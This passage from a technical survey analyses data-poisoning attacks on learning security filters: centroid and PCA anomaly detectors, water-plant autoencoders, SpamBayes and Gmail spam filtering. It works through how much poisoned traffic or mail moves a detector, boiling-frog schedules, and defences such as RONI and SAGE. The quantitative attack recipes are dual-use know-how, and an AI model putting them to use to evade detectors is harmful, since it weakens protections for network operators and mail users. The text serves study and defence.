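Even random dropping depends on the attacker being unable to predict which requests will be dropped. Suppose an operator picks 80% of all addresses at random, once, and blocks them for the whole attack. At first, A is 0.2 and R is 0.8, so the combined error is 1. An attacker with machines at many addresses can see which ones get through and send everything from those. A then rises to 1 while R stays at 0.8, and the combined error becomes 1.8. If the filter makes a new random decision for every request, the expected combined error stays at 1, even when the attacker knows the probability and has seen every earlier decision.

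## Network anomaly detectors moved a little at a time

Unlike a signature generator, which learns what attacks look like, an anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything that differs from it. This lets it catch attacks that nobody has seen before. Many of these detectors keep learning from the traffic they accept, so an attacker can send harmless traffic that gradually changes what the detector treats as normal until it accepts the attack.

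Some anomaly detectors block what they flag, and others only raise an alarm. Flagged traffic counts as dropped in both cases, so the error rates A and R work the same way.

### A ball around the average

Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov analysed one of the simplest anomaly detectors in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, whose final version appeared in 2012. Their detector turns each web request into a point, which is a long list of numbers recording how often each three-byte string occurs in it. It then computes the average of its training points, called the centroid, c. It accepts a new point x if

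$$\lVert x - c \rVert \le r,$$

so everything it accepts lies in a ball of radius r around the centroid. After accepting a point, the online version updates c. It ignores points that it rejects. The radius stays fixed, since operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and a detector that learned its own radius would give attackers something else to poison.

The attacker wants the detector to accept an attack that lies outside the ball. It can't change the detector's stored data, but it can send new requests that drag the ball towards the attack. The best place for each one is on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the attack. The detector would reject anything further out and not learn from it, while a point further in, or off to one side, would move the centre less towards the attack. Kloft and Laskov call this strategy greedy because each step moves the centre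 as far as possible towards the attack.

### How many points it takes

Suppose the detector starts with n ordinary points and never discards any. When the attacker adds its i-th point, the average covers n + i points, so the centre moves by r/(n + i). The total shift after i attack points is

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n+i}\right)\le r\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Each point moves the centre less than the one before. A shift of D radii therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with D. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph, but note that a detector that keeps all its past data also responds more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

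A detector can stay responsive by keeping n fixed and discarding old data whenever it accepts a new point. In the version easiest to analyse, it discards the equivalent of one average point. Each attack point then moves the centre by r/n, so i points move it by ri/n. The table gives the number of attack points needed when n = 1,000.

| Shift needed | Keeps everything | Discards an average point | Discards the oldest point |
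|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1r | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 3r | about 19,100 | 3,000 | about 1,670 |

The last column assumes that the original points average out to the original centre as they leave. Discarding the oldest point is easier to exploit than discarding an average one, though Kloft and Laskov treat the two as similar. The oldest points lie behind the moving centre, so replacing one moves the centre by more than r/n. Over a long attack, the centre moves about 2r for every n attack points, twice as fast as when average points are discarded.

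Kloft and Laskov simulated a rule that discards the stored point most similar to the new one, which preserves variety in the data and so might improve security. They used 100 stored points and between 2 and 100 features. The shift still grew linearly, and faster with more features. With enough features, the rule was less secure than discarding an average point.

A shift of 3r would make the detector much worse than random. Every request in the original ball would be at least 2r from the new centre, so the detector would flag all of them while accepting the attack it was meant to catch. A and R would both be 1, for a combined error of 2.

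### Real exploits were close to the edge

The attacks that Kloft and Laskov tested needed far less than this. They recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and drew a random sample to represent normal traffic. The attacks were 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. These exploits lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the ball.

Remembering everything hardly protects the detector against such short shifts. The first row of the table shows that a shift of 0.18r takes 197 attack points instead of 180. Long memory helps only when the history is already long. After a million ordinary requests, the same shift would take about 197,000 attack points, but the detector would also adjust very slowly to a redesigned website.

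Kloft and Laskov also ran the attack on real requests, against a detector that held 250 training points and discarded the one most similar to each new request. The attacker had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the training points, or 5 to about 88 requests. The centre moved at roughly half the speed predicted by the formula for discarding an average point. An attacker can't always make a real request match the ideal point, and the approximations tend to be long, which might make them conspicuous.

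### Normal traffic pulls the centre back

So far, the attacker has supplied all the new data. In practice, ordinary requests keep arriving too, and they pull the centre back.

Let ν be the attacker's share of the points that the detector learns from, and D the current shift in radii. If the detector discards an average point each time, an attack point pushes the centre forward by 1/n radii. A normal point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the centre back by D/n. These effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, or

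$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The expected shift never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who needs a larger shift than that will almost certainly fail if n is large. (Kloft and Laskov print this condition the wrong way round at one point, but their later calculations use the correct version.)

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.11r. The limit rises to r at 50% and 3r at 75%. In a flood at ten times the normal traffic, the attacker supplies 91% of the data and the limit is 10r, which offers no protection if the detector accepts the flood and learns from it.

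The formula also gives the smallest share that each exploit requires. This was between 13% and 15% for 15 of the 20 exploits, and between 5.5% and 10% for the other five. Simulated attacks agreed closely with these results. For the exploit furthest from the ball, the formula gave 15.2%, and the simulated attack failed at 14% but succeeded at 16%. For the closest one, the formula gave 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% but succeeded at 6%.

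Kloft and Laskov suggest that supplying so much traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site, but a quieter site would require few requests. Their recording contains 145,069 requests in ten days, or about ten a minute. An attacker could supply 15% of the total by sending fewer than two requests a minute. By their formula, with n = 1,000 and a share of 16%, a shift of 0.18r takes about 3,450 training requests in total, which would arrive in about five hours at this rate.

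### A cap on false alarms

The limit on the shift assumes that the detector accepts all normal requests, but as the ball moves, normal requests on the side it is moving away from begin to fall outside it. The detector rejects these requests and doesn't train on them, although they would have pulled the centre back most strongly. The attacker's share of the training data therefore rises.

Kloft and Laskov interrupt this process with a cap on false alarms. If the detector would reject more than a share α of normal requests, it stops learning from new traffic or, in their mathematical model, returns to its original centre. If normal traffic is symmetrical along the direction of the attack, the expected shift is at most

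$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0, this is the same limit as before. For an attacker with a 5% share, the limit rises from 0.053r to 0.058r with a cap of 0.5%, and to 0.063r with a cap of 1%. As α approaches 1, the limit disappears.

In their tests, the detector started with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and they judged 0.5% a reasonable cap. A much lower cap would turn learning off almost permanently.

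The cap prevents large shifts, but a successful attack may need only a small one. Moving the ball by 0.18r can let in an exploit without excluding many normal requests. The defence therefore still depends on the attacker having a small share of the data.

The cap more reliably keeps the detector from becoming worse than random. If R can't exceed 0.5%, the combined error can't exceed 1.005, even if the detector misses every attack. That might satisfy an operator who mainly wants to avoid harming legitimate users.

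But the operator has to count false alarms on traffic known to be normal, as Kloft and Laskov did with a separate set of normal requests. An operator who counted alarms on live traffic couldn't tell which were false, so an attacker could send junk to reach the cap and stop the detector from learning. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate with confidence. Even then, a sudden legitimate change in traffic would trigger the cap and stop the detector from adapting to the change.

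Another approach is to clean the data before learning from it. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues train many small models on different parts of earlier traffic and use them to screen the data for the next model. Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows those models could craft points that all of them accept.

### Poisoning a detector of unusual traffic volumes

The centroid detector learns an average. Other detectors also learn how measurements vary together, and an attacker can exploit this by making traffic more variable.

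Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector that Lakhina and colleagues had designed for backbone networks, the high-capacity networks that carry traffic between cities. The detector measures the traffic volume on each link every five minutes. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, for example over the course of a day. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which they vary most, and the detector treats these as the normal pattern. It raises an alarm when the residual, the part of the traffic that doesn't fit this pattern, is too large.

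Before launching a denial-of-service attack along one route through the network, the attacker sends extra traffic along that route in varying amounts while the detector is still learning. PCA picks out directions with high variance, so the learned pattern rotates towards the attacker's route. The later flood then looks like normal variation to the detector.

A small example shows two ways this helps the attacker. Suppose a network has two links. Traffic on link 1 swings over the day with a standard deviation of 10 units, and link 2 follows these swings at a fifth of the size. Both links also have random noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The detector learns one direction and raises an alarm if the residual exceeds three times its standard deviation in the training data. The attacker first adds random traffic to link 2 and later sends a flood of 30 units there.

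| Standard deviation of added traffic | Angle of learned direction from link 1 | Residual from the flood | Alarm threshold | Flood caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11° | 29 | 3 | Yes |
| 8 | 26° | 27 | 23 | Yes |
| 10 | 48° | 20 | 27 | No |
| 14 | 79° | 6 | 30 | No |

As the learned direction turns towards link 2, it accounts for more of the flood, so the flood's residual shrinks. The threshold also rises, because the poisoned training data has larger residuals. With moderate poisoning, the higher threshold weakens detection more than the smaller residual does.

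Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attack on data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. The detector learned four directions from a week of traffic measurements on 54 links, then looked for attacks in the following week.

One attacker switched the extra traffic on and off at random. Another used knowledge of the local traffic to add more when traffic at the start of its route was already high. The second method was more effective for the same amount of added traffic. The table gives the results that Rubinstein and colleagues highlight.

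| Extra traffic on the poisoned links | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% on average, for one week | 8% |
| 10% on average, for one week | 24% |
| Rising by 5% a week, for three weeks | 50% |

Learning more than four directions didn't help. This makes sense, because an additional direction may simply be the one the attacker has added.

These results show a large loss of accuracy, but not that the detector became worse than random. A detector that misses 50% of attacks is worse than random only if it also flags more than half of normal measurements. At one measurement every five minutes, that would be about a thousand false alarms a week, which an operator would surely notice.

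*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) calls this kind of poisoning an integrity attack because its purpose is to get hostile traffic accepted. An availability attack causes so many missed attacks and false alarms that the system becomes unusable. As with the worm writer's red herrings, missed attacks alone hardly make a detector worse than random, so an attacker who wants that result has to raise R too. Rubinstein and colleagues left attacks that raise PCA's false alarm rate for future work.

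### The boiling frog

In the two-link example, the attacker can't start by adding as much traffic as it eventually needs. The clean detector has a threshold of 3, so extra traffic with a standard deviation of 10 would set off many alarms while the attacker was still preparing.

The attacker can start by adding less traffic. If the added traffic has a standard deviation of 1, it will rarely cause alarms in the first week, but training on that week raises the threshold from 3 to about 4.2. The attacker can then add a little more in the second week. This is called a boiling-frog attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. It depends on each week looking much like the last, unlike the attack that misled the 2005 packet filter, which relied on abrupt changes.

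The 50% result in the table comes from an attack of this kind. If 5% is the rise in total traffic from one week to the next, the third week has about 16% more traffic than normal. That is a larger increase than in the one-week attack, but an operator who compares each week with the previous one never sees a rise of more than 5%.

Huang and colleagues compared four schedules in which the added traffic grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two faster schedules greatly increased the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. The differences are large because the growth compounds, doubling the added traffic in about 5 weeks at 15%, 14 weeks at 5%, and 70 weeks at 1%.

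An operator could look for a boiling-frog attack by comparing current traffic with a frozen model from several months earlier, as well as with last week's model. Slow, legitimate growth in traffic would look similar, so the operator would still have to work out which had caused the change.

### Robust estimates and their limits

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence for the same detector. The defence combines a robust form of PCA with a new way of setting the alarm threshold, so it addresses both problems in the two-link example.

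Ordinary PCA measures spread by variance, which squares each deviation from the average and so gives extreme values a lot of weight. A robust version uses a measure that depends less on them, commonly the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the measurements from their median. Suppose ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds 20 units of traffic to a tenth of the measurements. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 6, while the median absolute deviation rises only from 0.67 to about 0.77.

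A median is robust to unusual measurements only while they are a minority. If the attacker adds the same 20 units to half of the measurements, the median absolute deviation and the standard deviation both rise to about 10. The attacker who switched extra traffic on and off at random added it about half the time, so a robust measure of spread doesn't guarantee protection even against that simple method.

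The researchers reported that their robust detector withstood poisoning and had a significantly lower false alarm rate than ordinary PCA when the training data was poisoned. This suggests that the defence reduced both missed attacks and false alarms. A fall in missed attacks alone would have been less convincing, because a detector can always miss fewer attacks by raising more alarms.

Robust versions of PCA can also do worse than ordinary PCA on clean data. Ordinary PCA finds the directions that explain as much of the variance as possible, so any robust alternative can at best match it on that measure. If the robust version ignores an unusual but legitimate pattern, such as a large weekly backup, the pattern ends up in the residual. The operator then has to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

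How much this matters depends on the robust method and its settings. *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (2018) describes a different method, which separates traffic data into a regular pattern and a small number of exceptions. A single setting controls how readily it treats something as an exception. When this setting was tuned for attack detection, the method beat both ordinary PCA and its own results with a standard setting. The experiment didn't involve poisoning, but it shows that robust PCA need not be worse at finding ordinary attacks. However, this tuning requires examples of attacks, and an operator may not have good examples of future ones.

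Setting the threshold from trusted data can help even if the learned pattern is wrong. In the third row of the two-link example, the threshold is 27 and the residual from the flood is 20. If the operator kept the poisoned direction but set the threshold using clean traffic, the threshold would fall to about 18 and the detector would catch the flood. In the last row, the threshold would fall only from 30 to about 28, still far above the flood's residual of 6.

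### Detectors in a water treatment plant

Sensors in industrial control systems measure physical processes that follow regular patterns, which might seem to make these systems easier to protect. For instance, the water level in a filling tank should rise at a rate that matches the flow into it. Detectors for these systems often use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large reconstruction error indicates something unusual.

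*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tests gradual poisoning of autoencoders that keep learning, using data from SWaT, a water treatment testbed. Two algorithms searched for poisoned sensor readings that would let an attack through without causing alarms or false positives on valid data. They succeeded for four out of ten attacks, but poisoning made a difference in only three. The other one didn't need any poisoning because the detector's error was already below the threshold. When the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, neither algorithm could poison the detector for that attack.

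The researchers concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate. That seems fair for these two algorithms under these conditions, but a failed search doesn't prove that no poisoned readings would work. Three in ten is also still a serious risk for a water plant. The tests required the detector to keep working normally on valid data, so an attacker who didn't mind causing false alarms would have more options. However, the amount of poison required grew in proportion to the size of the training set, as it does for a centroid detector with a fixed memory. The researchers used training data only ten times as long as each attack to save computing time, and a detector with a longer history should be harder to move.

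A more recent study, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026), compares 11 detectors of many kinds on data from the same testbed. The researchers trained each detector on supposedly normal data, then again on contaminated data. One test added randomly chosen recorded attacks to the normal data, another added the recorded attacks closest to the normal average, and a third added noise to some of the normal measurements. Contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data.

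Adding attacks to the training data did the most damage, especially to detectors that judge a measurement by its distance from nearby training points or by how densely those points are packed. This is unsurprising, because even a few recorded attacks can give a later, similar attack close neighbours in the training data. PCA was among the more stable methods, and the neural networks fell between it and the distance and density detectors. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it withstood contamination.

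The result for PCA does not necessarily contradict the Abilene experiments, because the two studies tested different threats. Ozbek and colleagues mixed in existing attack data without designing it to mislead any particular detector. Rubinstein and colleagues' attacker chose traffic that would add variance along the route it planned to attack. Ozbek and colleagues also set every detector's threshold using clean data, which removes part of the problem in the two-link example. They warn that this may be optimistic, because whatever contaminates the training data might also contaminate the data used to set the threshold.

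Their detectors also trained only once, so the study doesn't show what would happen if an attacker could respond to each update. Offline tests can still help an operator choose a method. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* gives a way to estimate the minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker would need against three common detectors, and checks the estimates against the actual numbers on standard datasets. An operator could compare such an estimate with how much traffic an outsider can realistically supply between reviews of the model. Against the centroid detector with 1,000 stored points, an attacker who supplied all the new data needed about 180 requests for the most distant exploit.

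## Spam filters retrained on incoming mail and user reports

A spam filter learns from labeled examples of spam and legitimate mail. The labels may come from an administrator, the filter's own decisions, or users who click a button. An attacker who can't change the labels can still do a lot of damage by choosing which words to put in spam.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to poison SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for instance every week, on all the mail its users receive.

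SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Suppose that a word w appears in N_S(w) of the N_S spam messages in the training data, and in N_H(w) of the N_H legitimate ones. Its raw score is

$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

This is unreliable for a word that the filter has seen only once or twice, so SpamBayes pulls it towards a default value x:

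$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s+N(w)}.$$

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how strongly the default counts.

To score a whole message, SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and takes up to 150 of the others, starting with the most extreme. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a way of pooling independent pieces of statistical evidence. For n words, it calculates

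$$I=\frac{1+H-S}{2},\qquad H=\Pr\Big(\chi^2_{2n}>-2\sum_w\ln f(w)\Big),$$

where χ² is a chi-square random variable with 2n degrees of freedom, and S is the same as H but with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). Words typical of legitimate mail push H towards 0, and words typical of spam push S towards 0. A message with strong evidence of both kinds has H and S near 0 and scores about 0.5. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

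For example, a legitimate message with ten informative words that each score 0.05 has a total score of almost 0. If an attacker raised two of those word scores to 0.95, the message would score 0.06 and still count as legitimate. With three raised, it would score 0.23, which counts as unsure, and with eight, it would score 0.94, which counts as spam.

### How spam makes ordinary words suspicious

The attacker raises these scores by sending spam full of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels it as spam, and at the next retraining SpamBayes increases the spam count of each of those words. This is clean-label poisoning, as in the flood filters.

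The table shows how 101 attack messages, each containing all four words, affect a filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. Nelson and colleagues give no values for x and s, so the example uses assumed values of x = 0.5 and s = 1.

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
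| Fairly common | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Rare | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| New | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Before the attack, the second word appears in 0.1% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, so its raw score is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.02) = 0.048, which the default raises to 0.052. After the attack, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.08%, and its score is 0.51. SpamBayes ignores scores in that range, so the filter no longer uses a word that was good evidence of legitimate mail.

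The attack has such a large effect because 101 messages, though a small fraction of all spam, are many compared with the number of messages that contain any particular word. The attack affects new words most. The name of a new client, for example, would have had no influence on the filter before the attack, but the filter now treats it as almost the strongest possible evidence of spam.

### The dictionary attack

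In a dictionary attack, each message contains as many words as possible. A spammer might do this to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that its users turn it off and see all the spam. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. They also simulated an ideal attack that contained every possible word. Adding 101 attack messages based on the Usenet list to 10,000 ordinary messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

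*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a fuller breakdown for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack messages making up 1% of the training data. The last two columns of the table show combined errors calculated from the paper's results. They differ because some mail programs deliver unsure messages to the inbox, while others put them in a separate folder where users may not see them.

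| Attack | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam marked spam | A + R, unsure delivered | A + R, unsure dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0% | 80% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| English dictionary | 23% | 12% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Usenet list | 29% | 24% | 99% | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Every word | 12% | 83% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.95 |

None of these filters did worse than random. Even under the ideal attack, the filter let no spam through, whereas a random filter that lost 95% of legitimate mail would let through 5% of spam. The attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so at the attack's limit the filter blocks everything and has a combined error of 1.

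The combined error is a poor measure of the harm here. If unsure messages go to the inbox, the English dictionary attack reduces this error from 0.21 to 0.14 because the filter catches more spam. But the filter also goes from losing almost no legitimate mail to losing 12% of it, and Barreno and colleagues consider a spam filter unusable once it loses 10%.

The attack also involves more data than its 1% share of messages suggests. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. If an operator limited the filter to learning 1,000 words from each message, 101 attack messages could cover the Usenet list only about once, and the rare word in the example would score 0.12 instead of 0.90.

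Smaller additions can do some harm too. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. These figures don't give R, but the legitimate share of blocked mail roughly doubled in the first test.

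### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block a particular message needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam that contains words likely to appear in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products.

In their test, the attacker sent 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the target's words correctly, which changed the classification of 60% of the 20 targets. (They describe 300 messages as 16% of the training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) Partial knowledge can be enough because a few suspicious words can change the result, as in the example with ten words, where three got an ordinary message classified as unsure.

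This attack barely affects the combined error. Losing one bid among 1,000 legitimate messages adds 0.001 to R, although the bid might matter more to the customer than the other 999 messages put together.

### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It trains two small filters, one with a candidate message and one without, then compares their accuracy on a separate set of labelled mail. If the candidate causes substantially more errors, the real filter doesn't train on it.

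In the first version, the small filters trained on 20 messages and classified 50 others, about half of them legitimate. RONI repeated this five times with different samples and averaged the results. On average, every dictionary attack message caused the filter to lose at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while no ordinary spam message caused a loss of more than 4.4. RONI could therefore reject all the attack messages without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary ones. The small training set helps because a 90,000-word message has a large influence on a filter trained on only 20 others.

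Barreno and colleagues then tested RONI with larger samples. It again rejected every dictionary attack message, but this time it also rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Without an attack, this reduced the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 97% to 95%. The share of spam the filter caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary spam resembles attack messages and makes the filter less accurate.

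RONI also made training take about a hundred times as long, although Barreno and colleagues hadn't optimised their program. They warn that RONI may reject examples of a new kind of spam because these differ from earlier spam, which would slow the learning that retraining is meant to provide. RONI also needs some trusted data, because the comparison depends on correct labels for the separate set of mail.

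RONI was much less effective against focused attacks. The table shows how often the filter still classified the target message as legitimate when attack messages made up 1% of the training data.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Even when the attacker guessed every word, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages. The attack causes the filter to misclassify a future message, and RONI can detect this damage only if the labelled mail contains something similar. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites the 2008 study and describes defending against focused attacks as a persistent challenge.

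### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues' other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds after the attack has raised the scores. If poisoning raises every message's score without changing how the messages rank, new thresholds can still separate spam from legitimate mail.

The defence trains a filter on half of the training mail and scores the other half. For each possible threshold t, it counts the spam messages that score below t and the legitimate messages that score above it, since these are the ones a cut at t would misclassify. It then calculates

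$$g(t)=\frac{\text{spam below }t}{\text{spam below }t+\text{legitimate above }t}.$$

g rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. The defence sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95, or uses 0.10 and 0.90 for a narrower unsure range.

Against dictionary attacks, this defence stopped the filter from marking any legitimate mail as spam, and the filter labelled only a moderate amount of it unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam unsure, even when attack messages were only 1% of the inbox. If unsure messages go to the inbox, R is 0 and A is close to 1, so the combined error is about the same as with no filter. The spammer would get spam delivered without anyone turning the filter off. Nelson and colleagues did not report testing this defence against focused attacks.

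### Harm that only a group of messages causes

Another weakness of RONI is that it tests messages one at a time. Suppose one of its small filters has trained on 50 spam and 50 legitimate messages, and a word appears in five of the legitimate ones and no spam. With the same assumed settings as before, the word scores 0.08. After one attack message, the word scores 0.21 and a legitimate message with ten such words scores 0.03, so the filter still accepts it. After ten, the word scores 0.62 and the legitimate message scores 0.73, so the filter marks it as unsure. RONI would detect no harm from any of the ten attack messages individually.

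An attacker can design poison to exploit this. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) presents StingRay, an attack built from examples that each have little effect. RONI reversed none of StingRay's successful attacks on a predictor of which software flaws attackers would exploit. It finished running on 97 successful attacks against an Android malware detector and reversed none of those either. A variant that checked each example's effect on the attacker's target reversed only 15% of the attacks on the malware detector and 40% of those on the exploit predictor, and a real defender wouldn't normally know the target. These results show that the weakness is real, but neither system was a spam filter, so they don't show how easily a spammer could exploit it.

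Another approach is to look for the attack messages as a group. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) models spam as a mix of up to two kinds of message with different word frequencies. In its tests on a naive Bayes filter, almost all the attack mail ended up in the second group, which left the filter's model of ordinary spam nearly unchanged. Accuracy stayed around 90% with up to 100,000 attack messages, while the standard filter's accuracy fell rapidly above 20,000. This works when attack messages resemble each other and differ from other spam, so an attacker who varied them more might do better.

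### False reports in Gmail

All the attacks on SpamBayes above use messages that the recipient labels as spam. To make a filter accept more spam, an attacker would rather have its messages labelled legitimate. Barreno and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to send the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The attacker could first send "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which looks harmless but is the same to a filter that looks only at which words appear. If the filter learns that this message is legitimate, it becomes more likely to accept the sales pitch. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) likewise adds an attack that gets spam into the inbox.

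User reports give attackers a more direct way to choose labels. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes how Gmail used clicks on its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. The clicks and automatic classifications both contributed to a reputation score for each sender, and Gmail immediately marked mail from senders with very low scores as spam. Gmail also used the clicks as training data for rules it learned automatically.

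Honest reports were scarce because many users rarely or never clicked the reporting buttons, and few checked their spam folders for mistakes. Taylor and colleagues warned that if fewer than half of recipients reported a new kind of spam, a carelessly designed system could learn most copies of it as legitimate. Scarcity also gives false reports more influence. If 1% of a million recipients report a message as spam, an attacker with 15,000 accounts could outvote those 10,000 reports in a simple count. Google's system was not this simple, because it used various heuristics to choose its training data.

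Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018.

This is good evidence that real attackers try to poison a deployed filter, but not that they succeeded. Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports or accounts the attackers used, whether the filter changed, or how much extra spam got through. Without error rates from before and during the campaigns, nobody outside Google can tell whether Gmail's filter got worse at all, let alone worse than random dropping.

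Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data. Attackers can get around such limits by using more accounts, which he notes are sold on underground forums. He also recommends running each new classifier alongside the previous one on the same traffic, and requiring it to classify a trusted collection of attacks and normal content correctly before it goes into service. Unlike RONI, these checks test the combined effect of all the new training data. The trusted collection could still miss a focused attack if it contains nothing like the target, and comparing each classifier only with the previous one could miss a boiling-frog attack.

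Users can also falsely report legitimate content, which would raise R instead of A. Bursztein gives the example of a group from the forum 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. That attack targeted the app's ranking, though, and he doesn't say that it corrupted a filter.

A news search for 2025 and 2026 found no well-documented case of attackers corrupting a deployed filter through user feedback, though there may be cases that companies haven't disclosed. A sudden rise in spam is not enough to show that a filter was poisoned. In January 2026, many Gmail users found promotions and possible scams in their main inboxes, but La Opinión's *Gmail se está llenando de spam y no es tu culpa* (2026) attributes this to a fault in Google's filtering system. Google acknowledged the problem and warned users that some messages had not gone through the usual spam checks.

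### Cleaning with a few verified examples

The more recent *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) removes poisoned images from training data using a small set of examples that an expert has checked. Earlier defences of this kind use only examples known to be clean, and often need hundreds or thousands of them. SAGE also uses examples known to be poisoned. Its standard set for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, contains just 22 examples: 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones.

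A neural network trained on a different image collection first turns each image into a list of numbers, so that SAGE can measure how similar two images are. SAGE then estimates the probability that image i is poisoned as a weighted average over the verified examples:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}},$$

where g_j is 1 for verified poison and 0 for a clean example, and τ controls how much more the closest examples count. It removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose that τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.7 to all 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisoned ones is 0.9, its estimated probability is 0.57 and SAGE removes it. If that similarity is only 0.85, the estimate is 0.41 and the image stays.

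Han and colleagues tested SAGE on attacks designed to make a classifier mislabel one chosen image, which resemble focused attacks on a spam filter. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and cut the attacks' success rate from 15–100% to at most 5%. It removed less than 2% of the training data, though a third to a half of the images it removed were clean. On a harder collection with 200 classes, it found only about half of the poison, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Attacks that plant a hidden trigger still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time with SAGE in use.

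Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on fixed collections of images, not on text or a stream of incoming data, and they say that other kinds of data would need separate evaluation. They also assume that the expert's labels are correct and that the remaining poison resembles the verified examples. An attacker could weaken the second assumption by making the poison more varied. In a stream, the attacker could also switch to a new kind of poison after each round of checking, so the verified examples would always come from the previous attack.

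## Classifiers updated by gradient steps: attacks, defences and guarantees

SpamBayes learns by counting words, so a poisoned message adds at most one to each count. Neural networks and many simpler classifiers learn by gradient steps. After each example or small batch, the system adjusts its weights slightly to reduce its error on that data. The size of the adjustment depends on the current weights, which makes the effect of a poisoned example harder to predict. But for simple classifiers, researchers have worked out how quickly an attacker can move the weights and which defences can stop the attack.

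### How one example moves a linear classifier

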